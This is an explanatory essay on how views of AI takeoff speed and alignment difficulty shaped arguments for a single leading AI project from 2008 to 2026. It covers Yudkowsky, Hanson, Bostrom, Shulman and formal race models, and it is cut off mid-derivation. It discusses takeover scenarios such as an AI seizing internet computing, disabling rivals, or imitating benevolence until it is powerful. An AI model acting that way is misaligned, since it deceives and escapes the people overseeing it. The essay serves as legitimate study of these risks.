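# How beliefs about takeoff and alignment difficulty shaped support for a single AI leader, 2008–2026

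## What a single AI leader is, and why speed and difficulty matter

A single AI leader is one project, company, country or alliance that is clearly ahead of all others in developing artificial intelligence. Since at least 2008, people who worry about very powerful AI have disagreed about whether such a leader would make the arrival of that AI safer. Supporters reason that a developer with no close rivals can take more time to make its AI safe. Opponents fear giving one group so much power, or doubt that the leader would take the extra time. Much of the dispute depends on how fast people expect AI to improve once it is about as capable as humans, and how hard they think it is to make such a system do what its developers intend.

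### Takeoff

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. People who argue about takeoff often conflate how long it lasts, whether it includes a sudden jump, and whether it stays within one project.

A fast takeoff lasts days to months and leaves little warning or time to adjust. A slow takeoff lasts years, and weaker AI changes the world before the strongest arrives. Some authors distinguish the two by economic growth instead of duration. Even a slow takeoff could be fast by historical standards. The textbook chapter *Takeoff*, from the French AI safety centre CeSIA, cites a comparison with the Industrial Revolution running 10 to 100 times faster. People who expect a fast takeoff usually cite recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces more capable AI, so each gain speeds up the next. The length of a takeoff matters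 for safety because developers now find problems, such as ways to trick a model into ignoring its rules, and fix them in the next version. A slow takeoff leaves time for many such rounds, while a fast one may leave time for only one attempt.

A jump is an advance that forecasters did not expect. Very quick progress can still follow a curve they drew in advance, and there can be occasional jumps even when progress is slow. Nuclear weapons were a jump in explosive power, while computer processors improved along a fairly steady trend. If progress is smooth, a developer can test safety methods on weaker systems and have some confidence that they will work on the next ones.

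A local takeoff happens inside one project and leaves the rest of the world behind. Fast takeoffs are more likely to be local because the same lead in time gives the front-runner a larger advantage in capability. Suppose two projects follow the same path, but one has a six-month lead. If capability, on some measure, doubles every six months, the front-runner is twice as capable as the follower. If it doubles every month, the front-runner is 64 times as capable. This assumes that the follower cannot copy, buy or steal the front-runner's work.

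Speed and locality are only loosely linked, however. Issawiki's *Comparison of AI takeoff scenarios* sets out five views. In one of them, AI changes the world well in advance and no project suddenly leaps past everyone else, but a single project still gets massively ahead. The wiki comments that this combination looks unstable, since a project with that much power could soon open a gap in capability too. Issawiki's *Soft-hard takeoff* describes a mixed case, in which takeoff is gradual until AI is somewhat below human level and then becomes fast and local. The think tank CFG puts speed of progress on one axis of its scenarios and concentration of development on the other.

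### Alignment and its difficulty

Alignment is the work of making an AI system reliably do what its developers intend. Alignment difficulty is how much time, skill and money that takes for a powerful system. In a well-known chart, Chris Olah of the AI company Anthropic compared possible levels of difficulty to building a steam engine, running the Apollo programme and solving P versus NP, a central unsolved question in computer science.

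*Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty* ranks how hard alignment could be by which technique would be enough. At level 1, a system does the common-sense version of what it is told. At levels 2 and 3, feedback on its behaviour from people or other AI systems is enough. Beyond level 3, good behaviour in tests is no longer strong evidence of alignment, because a capable system may have learned to look good to its judges. Levels 4 to 6 therefore require ways to supervise work that people cannot check unaided, including AI assistance and tools that read a model's internal processes. At level 7, researchers must run experiments on dangerous but still contained systems. At level 8, even those experiments fail, and researchers need a theory in advance. Level 9 requires abandoning deep learning, the basis of current AI, and at level 10 alignment is impossible.

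Good behaviour in current models does not show how hard alignment will be. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Evan Hubinger, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, judged most current models "pretty well aligned" but remained very worried. People could still read and check what those models did, and developers had done little training on tasks that reward pursuing real-world goals over long periods, such as running a business. Hubinger expected the most dangerous misalignment to come from that kind of training.

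### Four kinds of leader

The phrase "single leader" covers arrangements that have little in common politically.

A singleton is a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) gave it the power to prevent any threat to its own supremacy and to control the main features of its domain, such as taxation and territory. A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a dictatorship, a superintelligent machine that nobody could thwart or, in principle, a moral code that everyone followed and enforced. A singleton has no rivals, so it ends arms races. But if it goes bad, no other state can overtake it, and its people have nowhere to emigrate.

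A single AI leader could be a secret project to build powerful AI. Outsiders would not race against a project they had not heard of, but they could not check its work either. The leader could also be a company, which is much more ordinary and has competitors, customers and a government above it. If the leader is a country or alliance, it may contain several companies that are racing each other hard.

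These can turn into one another. *AGI and World Government*, from the research organisation Forethought, considers one route, in which the first project to build AGI (artificial general intelligence, AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work) could become a de facto world government if AI improves itself fast enough. Bostrom calls an advantage large enough to achieve complete world domination a "decisive strategic advantage".

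A person can consistently favour one kind of leader and oppose another. Someone might welcome a world republic but dread a company that outgrew every government. An official might want the United States to stay well ahead of China and also want the American AI companies to remain separate. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) offers reasons for both of the official's preferences. A longer national lead would give the United States more time to pause later, while merging the companies would remove the competitors best placed to expose misconduct and might prompt China to speed up. The note tentatively concludes that a merger would probably do more harm than good because it concentrates power.

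### The argument in four premises

Stripped of particular names, the case for a leader runs as follows.

1. Someone will build very powerful AI, whatever careful developers decide.
2. Rivals close behind force a developer to hurry, at the expense of safety.
3. A developer with a large enough lead can afford to take care.
4. This developer would use the time for care.

If all four hold, the world is safer with this developer clearly ahead.

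The first premise weakens if governments can agree to hold the technology back. 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes a scenario in which the United States and China strike a verified deal and superintelligence arrives only in 2040, after a cautious decade. The agreement provides the time, so nobody has to be ahead. People who think such a deal is achievable have much less reason to want a single leader.

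Economic theory gives the second premise some support. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises earlier models in which a prize for arriving first weakens the incentive to be safe, and in which splitting an industry into more firms shifts its resources toward speed. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that even responsible officials or developers may cut corners if they believe the winner could gain a decisive advantage.

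*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) adds a little experimental evidence. In it, 338 participants played a race in pairs. In each round a player chose Safe development, worth one step, or Unsafe development, worth one and a half steps and a higher immediate payoff. Unsafe choices raised the player's own chance of a setback if they won or tied, up to a ceiling of 10%, 60% or 90%. The results did not support the hypotheses registered in advance. Raising the ceiling from 60% to 90% made no significant difference to players' choices, and neither did their attitudes to risk. In an exploratory analysis, players chose Unsafe more often after their opponent had done so, and those who were behind chose it more often than those who were ahead.

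The effect of position was fragile, though. It was statistically significant in one full version of the analysis (p = 0.048) but not in another (p = 0.113), and it applied to rounds after both players had chosen Safe. For players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe opponent, the estimates point slightly the other way, with larger leads associated with more risk. Winners also tended to have played Unsafe more than losers. This is a problem for the fourth premise, because the competitor who takes the lead in a race may be the one who was least careful.

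A formal model in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) bears on both the second and third premises. Two firms choose at every moment how fast to advance, from standing still to a maximum speed. A safety threshold, which represents the state of alignment research, rises at a constant speed below that maximum. While the more capable firm is above the threshold, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits, and this risk does not fall as that firm moves further above it. When the risk is low enough, both firms race. When it is high, racing is not an equilibrium, because at least one firm would gain by doing something else. In between, either racing or mutual restraint can be an equilibrium. Whether a close rival forces a firm to rush therefore depends on how dangerous rushing is, and in practice on how dangerous the firms believe it is.

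The same set-up shows how long a lead has to be. If capability is measured in months of full-speed development, a follower at full speed closes a gap of *G* months in *G* months. A leader that pauses *D* months above the threshold waits *D*/*g* months for safety to catch up, so its lead covers the whole pause only if *G* is at least *D*/*g*. A leader three months above the threshold needs a six-month lead if safety advances at half of full speed, and a thirty-month lead if safety advances at a tenth of full speed. Harder alignment means a smaller *g*, and the required lead grows quickly as *g* shrinks. Holding *g* fixed is perhaps too pessimistic, since a leader might use its own AI systems for safety research and shorten the wait.

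*Distillation of the ai2040 alignment roadmap* summarises a plan that depends on a responsible company having a lead of 1 to 12 months. The plan assumes that the company's managers would accept a costly slowdown of several months and spend most of the lead on safety work done largely by AI. Even then, according to the roadmap, takeover by misaligned AI is arguably the most likely outcome, and real companies are likely to behave less reasonably than the plan requires.

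They doubt the fourth premise, which is about character and institutions more than technology. Hubinger thinks developers are up to the challenge if alignment is only a steam-engine problem. *If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine* replies that developers and governments who do not take the danger seriously enough will probably fail even then. Forethought points out that a government that merges its AI projects to beat China may find it politically harder to pause afterwards, even with a longer lead, because beating China was the reason for the merger. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) therefore recommends that any government-run project keep assessing how hard alignment is and stay able to turn back.

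### What a lead could buy

The value of a lead depends on takeoff speed and alignment difficulty together. In the table, "moderate" difficulty means months or a few years of careful work would be enough, using approaches researchers can already outline. "Hard" means the work would take far longer or require methods nobody has.

| | Moderate alignment | Hard alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Fast takeoff | Buys: a chance to finish the safety work before anyone else reaches the same point, and perhaps to stop careless projects afterwards. Worthless if: the takeoff starts before the work is nearly done, or the leader misuses its power. | Buys: a short delay, in which the leader can hold back and warn others. Worthless if: the leader goes ahead, since it is then merely the first to fail. |
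| Slow takeoff | Buys: months in which to test, repair and share safety methods. Worthless if: rivals catch up or steal the work, or the methods cost more than rivals will pay. | Buys: time to gather evidence of the danger and bargain for a general halt. Worthless if: rivals carry on, or the leader treats the lead as enough time to solve the problem. |

The table does not cover very easy alignment. If alignment is very easy, nobody needs a lead to make AI safe, and misuse and geopolitics become the larger worries, as *Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty* observes.

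The case for a single leader is strongest if takeoff is fast and alignment is moderately difficult. Those conditions also require the most trust in the leader. Nobody can build up a lead during a takeoff that lasts weeks, so the right developer has to be ahead before it starts, and whoever is ahead may end up with power over everyone else.

With a slow takeoff and moderate alignment difficulty, a lead is worth less and is less dangerous, because others remain strong enough to object. If the leader finds an alignment method that barely slows its users down, it can give the method away and rivals will use it. But rivals who are racing hard will decline a method that does slow them down, according to *Distillation of the ai2040 alignment roadmap*, and the leader's care will then protect only its own systems.

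If alignment is hard, the argument reverses, because a careful leader would have to stop, and stopping helps only if the others stop too. Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, estimates that there would be about ten years for safety work under a strong international agreement, one to three years if the US government secures the time, and two to nine months if a leading company relies on its own lead. Greenblatt puts the risk of AI takeover at 7% with the agreement and 75% if developers make almost no dedicated safety effort.

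## The 2008 case for one careful project

In 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at a small Californian non-profit called the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, argued that the first sufficiently powerful AI could settle humanity's future, so somebody had to build it correctly at the first attempt. He made the argument in "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk", a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks*. The leader he had in mind was a research project with enough will, talent and money for one task, and it did not need the backing of a country or a large company. He called an aligned system "Friendly AI", meaning an AI whose benevolent goals stay the same however much it rewrites itself.

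### Local and majoritarian strategies

Yudkowsky sorted plans for reducing the risk by how many people have to cooperate. A unanimous strategy fails if even one small group defects. A majoritarian strategy needs a majority of some large body, such as a legislature or the United Nations, to go along. A local strategy needs only a capable group in one place. He considered unanimous strategies unworkable. He thought majoritarian ones sometimes succeed, but take decades, enormous effort and some luck. Raising $100 million for a local strategy is also hard, but he thought it far easier than changing global politics.

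Yudkowsky considered four possibilities for what AI systems might be able to do to people and to one another, because the strategies that can work depend on those abilities.

| What AI systems can do | What has to happen | Strategy |
|---|---|---|
| The first AI cannot cause a global catastrophe alone, and a majority of Friendly AIs can protect people from a few unFriendly ones. | Most AIs must be Friendly. | Majoritarian |
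| The first AI cannot cause a global catastrophe alone, and one Friendly AI, with the help of human institutions, can hold off any number of unFriendly ones. | Somebody must build a Friendly AI, though not necessarily first. | Local and easy |
| The first AI past some threshold can wipe out humanity if it is unFriendly, or protect humanity from later AIs if it is Friendly. | The first AI must be Friendly. | Local and difficult |
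| One unFriendly AI can destroy humanity even if Friendly AIs defend it, and no AI can stop researchers from building more. | Every AI must be Friendly. | Unanimous and hopeless |

In the majoritarian case, ordinary regulation could do a great deal. Laws could require researchers to report their safety methods and penalise those whose systems cause damage. Researchers would copy whatever worked, and people would survive the remaining mistakes.

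If a fast, local takeoff brings one AI from roughly human ability to overwhelming power in weeks, well-behaved systems elsewhere will be too weak to restrain it. But the same takeoff gives a small group a way to succeed, because a Friendly AI with that much power could protect everyone.

Yudkowsky called this the first-mover effect and gave three examples. An AI might improve itself to superintelligence within weeks, while other projects are too few and too far behind to respond. One of two nearly level AIs might develop molecular nanotechnology (machinery that builds things atom by atom) six hours before the other and disable its rival's research. Or one AI might absorb the internet's computing power and keep the others out. Even a six-hour lead could matter, because a mind running a million times faster than a human brain would do about 19,500 years of thinking in a week.

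Bayesian Investor's 2008 review of the book called some of its claims about speed implausible, but pointed out that the argument needs only an important first-mover advantage, which depends only weakly on speed. The internet example supports this, since whoever seizes a unique resource may be able to hold it whether takeoff is fast or slow. Speed matters more if the front-runner has only a head start, because a slower takeoff then gives governments and rivals time to act before the front-runner is out of reach.

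### Why the first AI had to be Friendly

The belief that alignment is hard strengthened the case for concentrating the effort in one project. If few people can make an AI Friendly, a plan that relies on most developers doing so will probably fail. If there is a first-mover effect, only one group has to do it, and only once. But that group must succeed on its first try, before anyone less careful finishes.

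Yudkowsky did not expect general progress in AI to help much with Friendliness. More computing power lets researchers get results from methods they do not understand. Evolution is the extreme case, since it produced intelligence with no understanding at all. But more computing power does not make Friendliness easier in the same way. He complained that nobody could see how neural networks reached their decisions, and that programs evolved by trial and error might do what people asked in tests but also do other things. His nightmare was that the field would develop powerful, public techniques that could produce AI but not Friendly AI, so that safety would require redoing three decades of work.

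In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010) illustrated how reliable an AI's changes to its own code would have to be. The AI might need to make a million changes in sequence without a catastrophe. If each change carried an independent one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe, the AI would get through all of them only about 37% of the time. They also warned that an unsafe AI might imitate benevolence until it was powerful.

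In a draft of the chapter, Yudkowsky (2006) argued that the danger was mistaken confidence. Researchers who know they cannot build a Friendly AI can decline to switch an AI on, but those who wrongly think they can build one will go ahead. A careful project therefore had to be willing to stop. Yudkowsky considered it acceptable to fail at both AI and Friendliness, but not to succeed at AI and fail at Friendliness.

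Yudkowsky thought sharp jumps in intelligence were likely, but he did not rest his case on that forecast alone. He argued that an AI designed to stay Friendly through a sudden jump should also stay Friendly through gradual growth, whereas a method meant for gradual growth may fail disastrously in a jump. If no jump came, researchers could switch to making most AIs Friendly, and their technical work would still be useful. This is a good reason to study the harder problem of sudden jumps, but a weaker reason to favour a single project, because racing to be first has its own drawbacks if takeoff is slow.

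### The premises

The 2008 case can be set out in five premises.

1. Somebody will build an AI that can improve itself. Yudkowsky doubted that regulation could prevent this, since computers are everywhere and only missing knowledge stands in the way.
2. The takeoff will probably be fast and local. The economist Robin Hanson attacked this premise. Hanson replied that innovations leak to competitors, that firms depend on one another for inputs, and that growth comes from many small improvements in many places.
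3. The AI that takes off can destroy humanity, or can stop other AIs from doing so. If Hanson is right about locality, this premise loses most of its support, because an AI surrounded by near-equals could do neither.
4. An AI will not be Friendly unless its makers solve a hard technical problem, and they may get only one attempt.
5. A small, careful group can solve that problem before anyone careless builds such an AI. Yudkowsky did not expect this group to need the supercomputers of its day, because understanding mattered more than brute force.

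It follows that such a group should finish first. Premises 1 and 5 depend on the belief that powerful AI requires insight more than equipment. If it needs enormous data centres, a small group cannot afford to build it, and governments can find whoever is building it.

In this version of the argument, a lead of days or hours might be enough to win but leaves almost no time for safety work, so the project has to solve Friendliness before takeoff begins.

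### The debate with Robin Hanson

Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about these premises in a long series of blog posts in late 2008. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts. "Foom" was their word for an AI improving its own capabilities very quickly.

Yudkowsky argued that a local takeoff could happen because an AI that does AI research can improve itself as well as its tools. People have invented farming, science and computers, but they could not use the proceeds to enlarge or speed up their own brains. The outcome depends on how many further improvements each improvement leads to, a number that Yudkowsky compared to the multiplication factor *k* in a nuclear chain reaction. If *k* is 0.9994, one improvement leads on average to about 1,700 in all before the process dies out, but if *k* is 1.0006, the process keeps growing. A small gain in ability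 when *k* is close to 1 could therefore make a very large difference.

The time between rounds also matters. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) gave the example of the first nuclear reactor, which had a *k* of 1.0006 and doubled its output every two minutes. If a small share of the neutrons had not been delayed, output would have doubled every tenth of a second at the same *k*. An AI that had to wait for new chip factories would likewise improve slowly, even above the threshold. Yudkowsky's takeoff is fast because the AI reinvests its gains immediately, by rewriting its software and buying or stealing time on existing computers. It is local because all of these steps could happen inside one project.

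Hanson asked what distinguished this story from a more familiar business plan. In his example, a hypothetical company called UberTool develops a set of tools that improve one another, and keeps the improvements private until its costs are low enough to enter and dominate most industries. An investor would want very good evidence before believing this.

Hanson thought the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart had come closest to trying it. Engelbart was among the first to understand how powerful computers would be, and in 1962 he proposed using them to create a set of rapidly improving tools. By 1968 his team could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext, email and video conferencing. Yet the team did not become radically more productive, even at improving its own tools. It lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson concluded that a few key insights are rarely enough, because most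 tools also need thousands of small ones, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's tools lacked the strong feedback of an AI whose output becomes part of the AI. He thought this kind of feedback largely explained why human brains took over the world from other species while Engelbart failed. Hanson did not see why AI systems would have a greater cumulative advantage than human teams with good tools. The Engelbart case shows that a head start on a general technology need not bring power, but it does not directly test Yudkowsky's mechanism, because Engelbart's researchers could not upgrade themselves.

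The two agreed on much of what would decide the matter. Hanson wrote that the best competitor in an industry becomes more dominant if earlier wins help with later ones, if a few design choices matter more than many small ones, or if the first to arrive can easily grab a valuable resource. It becomes less dominant if information leaks, if competitors share standards, or if firms need inputs from each other, because the winner's suppliers then gain too. He argued that farming and industry had produced less unequal results than earlier transitions mainly because information had become easier to copy, and he expected this to continue.

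Once Hanson clarified what the list measured, Yudkowsky accepted all of it and added some factors. He argued that AI projects that saw themselves as racing for a single great prize would share less than Engelbart had shared with fellow scientists, and that an AI that took over poorly defended computers could also defend them against others. Their disagreement was therefore about how strongly each factor would apply to self-improving AI.

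Yudkowsky and Hanson's disagreement about one team's power depended on how widely progress would be shared as well as how fast it would be. By Yudkowsky's account, which he noted Hanson had not confirmed, Hanson predicted that AI would eventually make the world economy double in somewhere between a month and a year, with growth coming from the whole economy and no single AI contributing more than a tiny fraction of the progress. Yudkowsky also allowed that a global population of AIs, as well as a single AI, might reach the threshold for explosive growth. Even when progress is fast, the leading team remains one participant among many if advances are shared, so it gains overwhelming power only if its own advances stay within the team.

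Their advice differed accordingly. Hanson told people who feared domination by one competitor to promote whatever makes success more equal, such as shared standards, leaks, antitrust rules and firms owning shares in each other. Yudkowsky thought nobody could count on such measures to prevent a first-mover effect, so his priority was to make the first AI safe. The two approaches can conflict, because leaks that keep a careful team from dominating also help careless teams catch up.

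### What Yudkowsky claimed about power

During the debate, Hanson accused Yudkowsky of trying to take over the world. Yudkowsky replied in a post called "Not Taking Over the World", arguing that if there is a hard takeoff and the programmers are skilled enough to specify an AI's goals, it takes some work to think of a way *not* to take over the world.

But Yudkowsky did not accept that superior power had to mean domination. In an earlier exchange with Hanson, he said that a mind more powerful than any other could still be Friendly if it did not kill people or tell them what to do. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, he wrote that whether a hard takeoff turned out well or badly would depend on the AI's goals.

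Yudkowsky and colleagues suggested that the AI's goals should be what people would have asked for if they had known more and thought faster, not a list of the programmers' current opinions. They observed that an AI with the explicit values of 1800 might now be fighting to bring back slavery. Their proposal addresses what the AI would do with its power, but leaves open who would decide that the design was ready and how anyone outside the project could check.

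### Did the Institute mean to build it?

The Singularity Institute renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. In 2025, users of the forum LessWrong disagreed about whether it had intended to be the careful project itself. Wei Dai's *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* (2025) originally described MIRI's plan of about 2013 as building a Friendly AI "to take over the world". After objections, Dai changed this to a "world-altering" Friendly AI. One objector, habryka, had spent several hours a week with MIRI researchers for about a decade and remembered the plan as making technical progress on alignment, creating a public research field and improving the judgement of important decision-makers.

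Documents from the period support parts of both accounts. In 2001, Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* described design features and an architecture for a benevolent AI. In a video that commenters on Dai's post date to 2011 or earlier, Yudkowsky said that the Institute's mission was to build a Friendly AI, and summed up the reasoning as "Someone has to do it. 'Someone' is us."

Yudkowsky and colleagues sounded more modest in their 2010 paper. They called the Institute too small to do all the necessary research and said it aimed to start research programmes that others could join. The work they listed included emulating human brains, building better institutions and finding ways to avoid an AI arms race, which Shulman had already written about. They also expected a treaty restricting AI to be hard to enforce, because the potential benefits and competitive advantages were so large. *Thoughts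 on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, an outside assessment, allowed that whoever developed a theory of Friendliness could either build the AI directly or pass the theory to others.

By 2013 MIRI saw building a smarter-than-human AI as a fallback. Luke Muehlhauser, then its executive director, reached a compromise with Yudkowsky on a new mission statement, which commenters quote under Dai's post. It committed MIRI to research, raising awareness and giving advice, and to building such an AI only "as necessary". Muehlhauser hoped MIRI would not need to build one.

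The evidence shows that Yudkowsky, at least, intended to build a Friendly AI, though his intention became more conditional over time. It does not show that anyone at the Institute wanted to rule the world personally. But habryka's distinction matters less if the 2008 reasoning is correct. On that reasoning, the first Friendly AI was valuable because it could stop every dangerous rival, so anyone who switched it on would have created an overwhelming power, whatever they wanted for themselves.

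Dai argued that the plan would have been bad even if alignment had turned out to be easy, because a small team working quickly and in secret could not be confident of finding every hidden flaw. Dai compared this to cryptography, where researchers have published security proofs and others have found years later that an assumption was wrong. In Dai's view, a sufficiently cautious team would therefore never have launched its AI, which made the plan pointless, and a team that did launch would have been reckless. Dai also objected that MIRI was relying on its own untested moral philosophy, that success would have given a small group enormous power, and that most of the world would not have agreed to this. Dai also blamed the plan for inspiring others, including DeepMind and OpenAI, to join the race.

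Steven Byrnes, partly playing devil's advocate, replied that an international project modelled on the physics laboratory CERN would probably share most of these faults, and that a very bad plan may still be the best available. Dai preferred to delay AI and first increase the number of exceptionally intelligent people, but Byrnes expected such people to speed up dangerous research as well as safety research. Byrnes also doubted that the Institute's plan to build AI had done much to start the race. Yudkowsky's talks and introductions had drawn people into the field, but these were separate from the plan, and DeepMind's founders probably expected the Institute to fail.

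Dai's point about hidden flaws is an objection to premise 5, and Byrnes's reply does not refute it. If every possible project would miss such flaws, that is a reason to delay all of them, provided delay is feasible. Another commenter defended a more limited version of the plan, in which a team tries to solve alignment and builds nothing if it fails. According to Dai, MIRI moved away from its original plan mainly because of new evidence that alignment was technically difficult, and its researchers later turned to more limited AI systems that would perform a single protective task.

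## Decisive strategic advantage and the danger of a race

Yudkowsky's first-mover effect required one AI to take off before anybody could respond. In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, asked more generally how large a head start one project would need, and how fast AI would have to improve, for that project to dictate the future. Carl Shulman, who worked with Yudkowsky at the Singularity Institute, asked what governments would do once they expected AI to offer that much power. Both thought that a leader might gain overwhelming power and worried that the race to become that leader could cause a catastrophe.

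### From a head start to a singleton

In his 2005 note on singletons, Bostrom argued that a singleton could end arms races and prevent a wasteful scramble to colonise space, which independent powers might be unable to stop. He thought it more likely than not that one would eventually form, since people had already moved from bands to city-states, nations and international bodies. A breakthrough in AI was one possible route, because whoever had a decisive lead could stop others from catching up. But he also suggested that a singleton formed before any such breakthrough might share the benefits more fairly than one formed by whoever made the breakthrough.

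In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom defined a decisive strategic advantage as a lead large enough for world domination. Its holder could decline to use it, so Bostrom treated gaining the advantage and forming a singleton as separate steps.

Whether anyone gains it depends first on the length of the takeoff. Bostrom called a takeoff fast if it lasts minutes, hours or days, moderate if it lasts months or years, and slow if it lasts decades or centuries. His moderate takeoff therefore covers much of what later writers call fast, and much of what they call slow. He expected a fast or moderate one, for a reason he put as a fraction:

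rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the amount of skilled effort going into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Bostrom called the point at which the AI contributes more to its own improvement than everyone else does the crossover. In his illustration, steady outside effort doubles the system's ability every 18 months until the crossover. The next doubling takes 7.5 months, and ability grows a thousandfold within about 18 months of the crossover. These figures assume that the system keeps getting easier to improve as it gets better, which nobody had shown.

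Bostrom then compared the length of a takeoff with the typical gap between rival projects. He estimated how long the runner-up took to match the leader in six twentieth-century military and space technologies. The gap was about 49 months for the atomic bomb, one month for human spaceflight and 60 months for missiles carrying several independently aimed warheads. If AI projects are similarly spaced, the first would almost certainly finish a fast takeoff before the second began. In a slow takeoff, several projects would be taking off at the same time. In a moderate one, either could happen.

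But one project can gain a large lead over another even when their takeoffs overlap. Bostrom imagined a takeoff lasting a year, with nine months from human level to the crossover and three more to superintelligence. A project with a six-month lead would reach superintelligence in month 12, while its rival would not reach the crossover until month 15.

Bostrom accepted that followers can reduce a leader's advantage by copying its work, though he thought a follower that fell far enough behind might no longer understand what to copy. An AI project might also keep secrets better than a human organisation, because a workforce of AI copies need not include any disloyal members.

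Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a reading guide to this part of the book, includes a dissent by the AI researcher Paul Christiano. He observed that new technologies usually spread, because their owners can earn more by selling them widely. A small group with better tools, he argued, will still do research more slowly than the rest of the world unless the tools make up for its size. A team with a billion-dollar budget would need something like a 10,000-fold jump in productivity to outcompete everyone else. A commenter objected that the team could win by theft or by defeating a few armies, without outproducing the world. Christiano replied that a dominant firm was more likely to have its assets confiscated than to get away with theft.

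Christiano nonetheless agreed that a very fast change in capability, especially an unexpected one, could produce a decisive advantage. The disagreement was over whether such a jump was likely. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, later argued that even a gradual takeoff could produce one.

Bostrom also considered whether the winner would use its power. The United States had a nuclear monopoly from 1945 to 1949, and some prominent intellectuals, including Bertrand Russell and John von Neumann, advocated threatening or launching a first strike to preserve it. The American government instead proposed international control of nuclear technology under the Baruch plan, which Stalin rejected because the Soviet Union could be outvoted. Bostrom listed several things that restrain people in such a position: reluctance to gamble everything, moral rules,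 uncertainty about what will happen, and each conspirator's fear of being pushed out by a smaller group. He thought these restraints would be weaker for a superintelligent AI. Even people would be less restrained if they were powerful enough to disarm everyone else without a casualty, and he was not sure there would be a good moral objection if their aim were a fair and representative world government.

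### Shulman on a race between states

In 2009 some writers wanted governments to slow AI down to allow more time to make it safe. Others, often citing the history of nuclear weapons, replied that any such regulation would fail because countries would compete with one another. In *Arms control and intelligence explosions*, Shulman (2009) examined how far the comparison with nuclear weapons holds.

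Shulman took the argument further in 2011 with Stuart Armstrong. An intelligence explosion, in which AI systems design better AI systems, speeds up research in every field. Shulman and Armstrong reasoned that a rival only months behind could therefore be many technological generations behind until its own explosion began. As a made-up example, if AI makes research 50 times faster, a six-month lead equals 25 years of ordinary progress. A country slightly behind in drones can still defend itself with older weapons, including nuclear ones, but they thought a lead of several generations was much more likely than a lead of one to let the leader safely disarm a nuclear-armed rival.

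People who expected AI to give its leader a decisive strategic advantage took some support from the early history of nuclear weapons. The United States first tested one in 1945, followed by the Soviet Union in 1949, Britain in 1952, France in 1960 and China in 1964. The gaps lasted years even though the Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and Britain had taken part in it. The claim that AI would speed up weapons development is the weaker part of the argument and is still disputed, since a new weapon has to be built and deployed as well as designed. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* allows for a superintelligent "wonder weapon" but warns that the nuclear comparison may exaggerate how immediate the effects would be. RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) considers whether AGI would overturn the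 nuclear balance or mainly give more actors destructive capabilities. A lead would offer less protection in the second case.

Shulman and Armstrong also thought that developing AI was dangerous in a way that developing the bomb had not been. Manhattan Project scientists briefly considered whether a test might ignite the atmosphere and calculated that it almost certainly would not. Shulman and Armstrong took the danger of an AI that only imitated benevolence much more seriously. A country that takes fewer precautions gets the benefit of arriving first, while everyone shares the risk. For example, giving an AI more computing power would speed up its work but leave people unable to supervise it in detail. Countries that think the risk is small are the most likely to accept it, and so to take the lead.

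They were fairly optimistic about alignment. They thought it very probable that developers could avoid these dangers with plenty of time and a careful, centralised effort. That belief makes time extremely valuable, and they looked first to an agreement between states to provide it.

The case for AI arms control was in one respect stronger than the case for nuclear arms control. A country can live with another nuclear power because deterrence is fairly stable, but anyone who sets off an intelligence explosion endangers every country, whether through an accident or by dominating the others. An agreement could prevent a race, allow stricter safety measures and let countries share the benefits.

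An agreement to control AI would also be harder to reach than one on nuclear weapons, because governments would be giving up assured economic gains to avoid a speculative danger. It would be harder to enforce too. Nuclear inspectors can look for uranium and specialised equipment, but Shulman and Armstrong thought AI research needed only skilled people and computers, so monitoring it would have to be extremely intrusive. A country that cheated successfully might also become too powerful to punish. Monitoring has become somewhat easier since then, because the most capable AI systems now need very large data centres.

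Shulman and Armstrong thought that if no agreement came in time, early AI systems might give some powers a decisive advantage without causing a disaster. Those powers could then enforce safety rules and "go slow" on the next steps. In this scenario, a leader would enforce arms control, but it would first have to win the race whose dangers Shulman and Armstrong had described. They also warned that a national monopoly might become a permanent dictatorship.

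### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models the danger of a race mathematically. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is *c* − *s*, so precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

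A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. The team does not care who wins if *e* is 0, and considers a rival's safe AI as bad as a disaster if *e* is 1.

Suppose all the teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead of the runner-up by *D*. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the runner-up can reason as follows.

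1. To win, it must choose a safety level just below *s* − *D*.
2. Its AI would then succeed with a probability of almost *s* − *D*, which is also its expected payoff.
3. If it lets the leader win, the leader's AI succeeds with probability *s*, and that success is worth 1 − *e* to the runner-up. Its expected payoff is *s*(1 − *e*).
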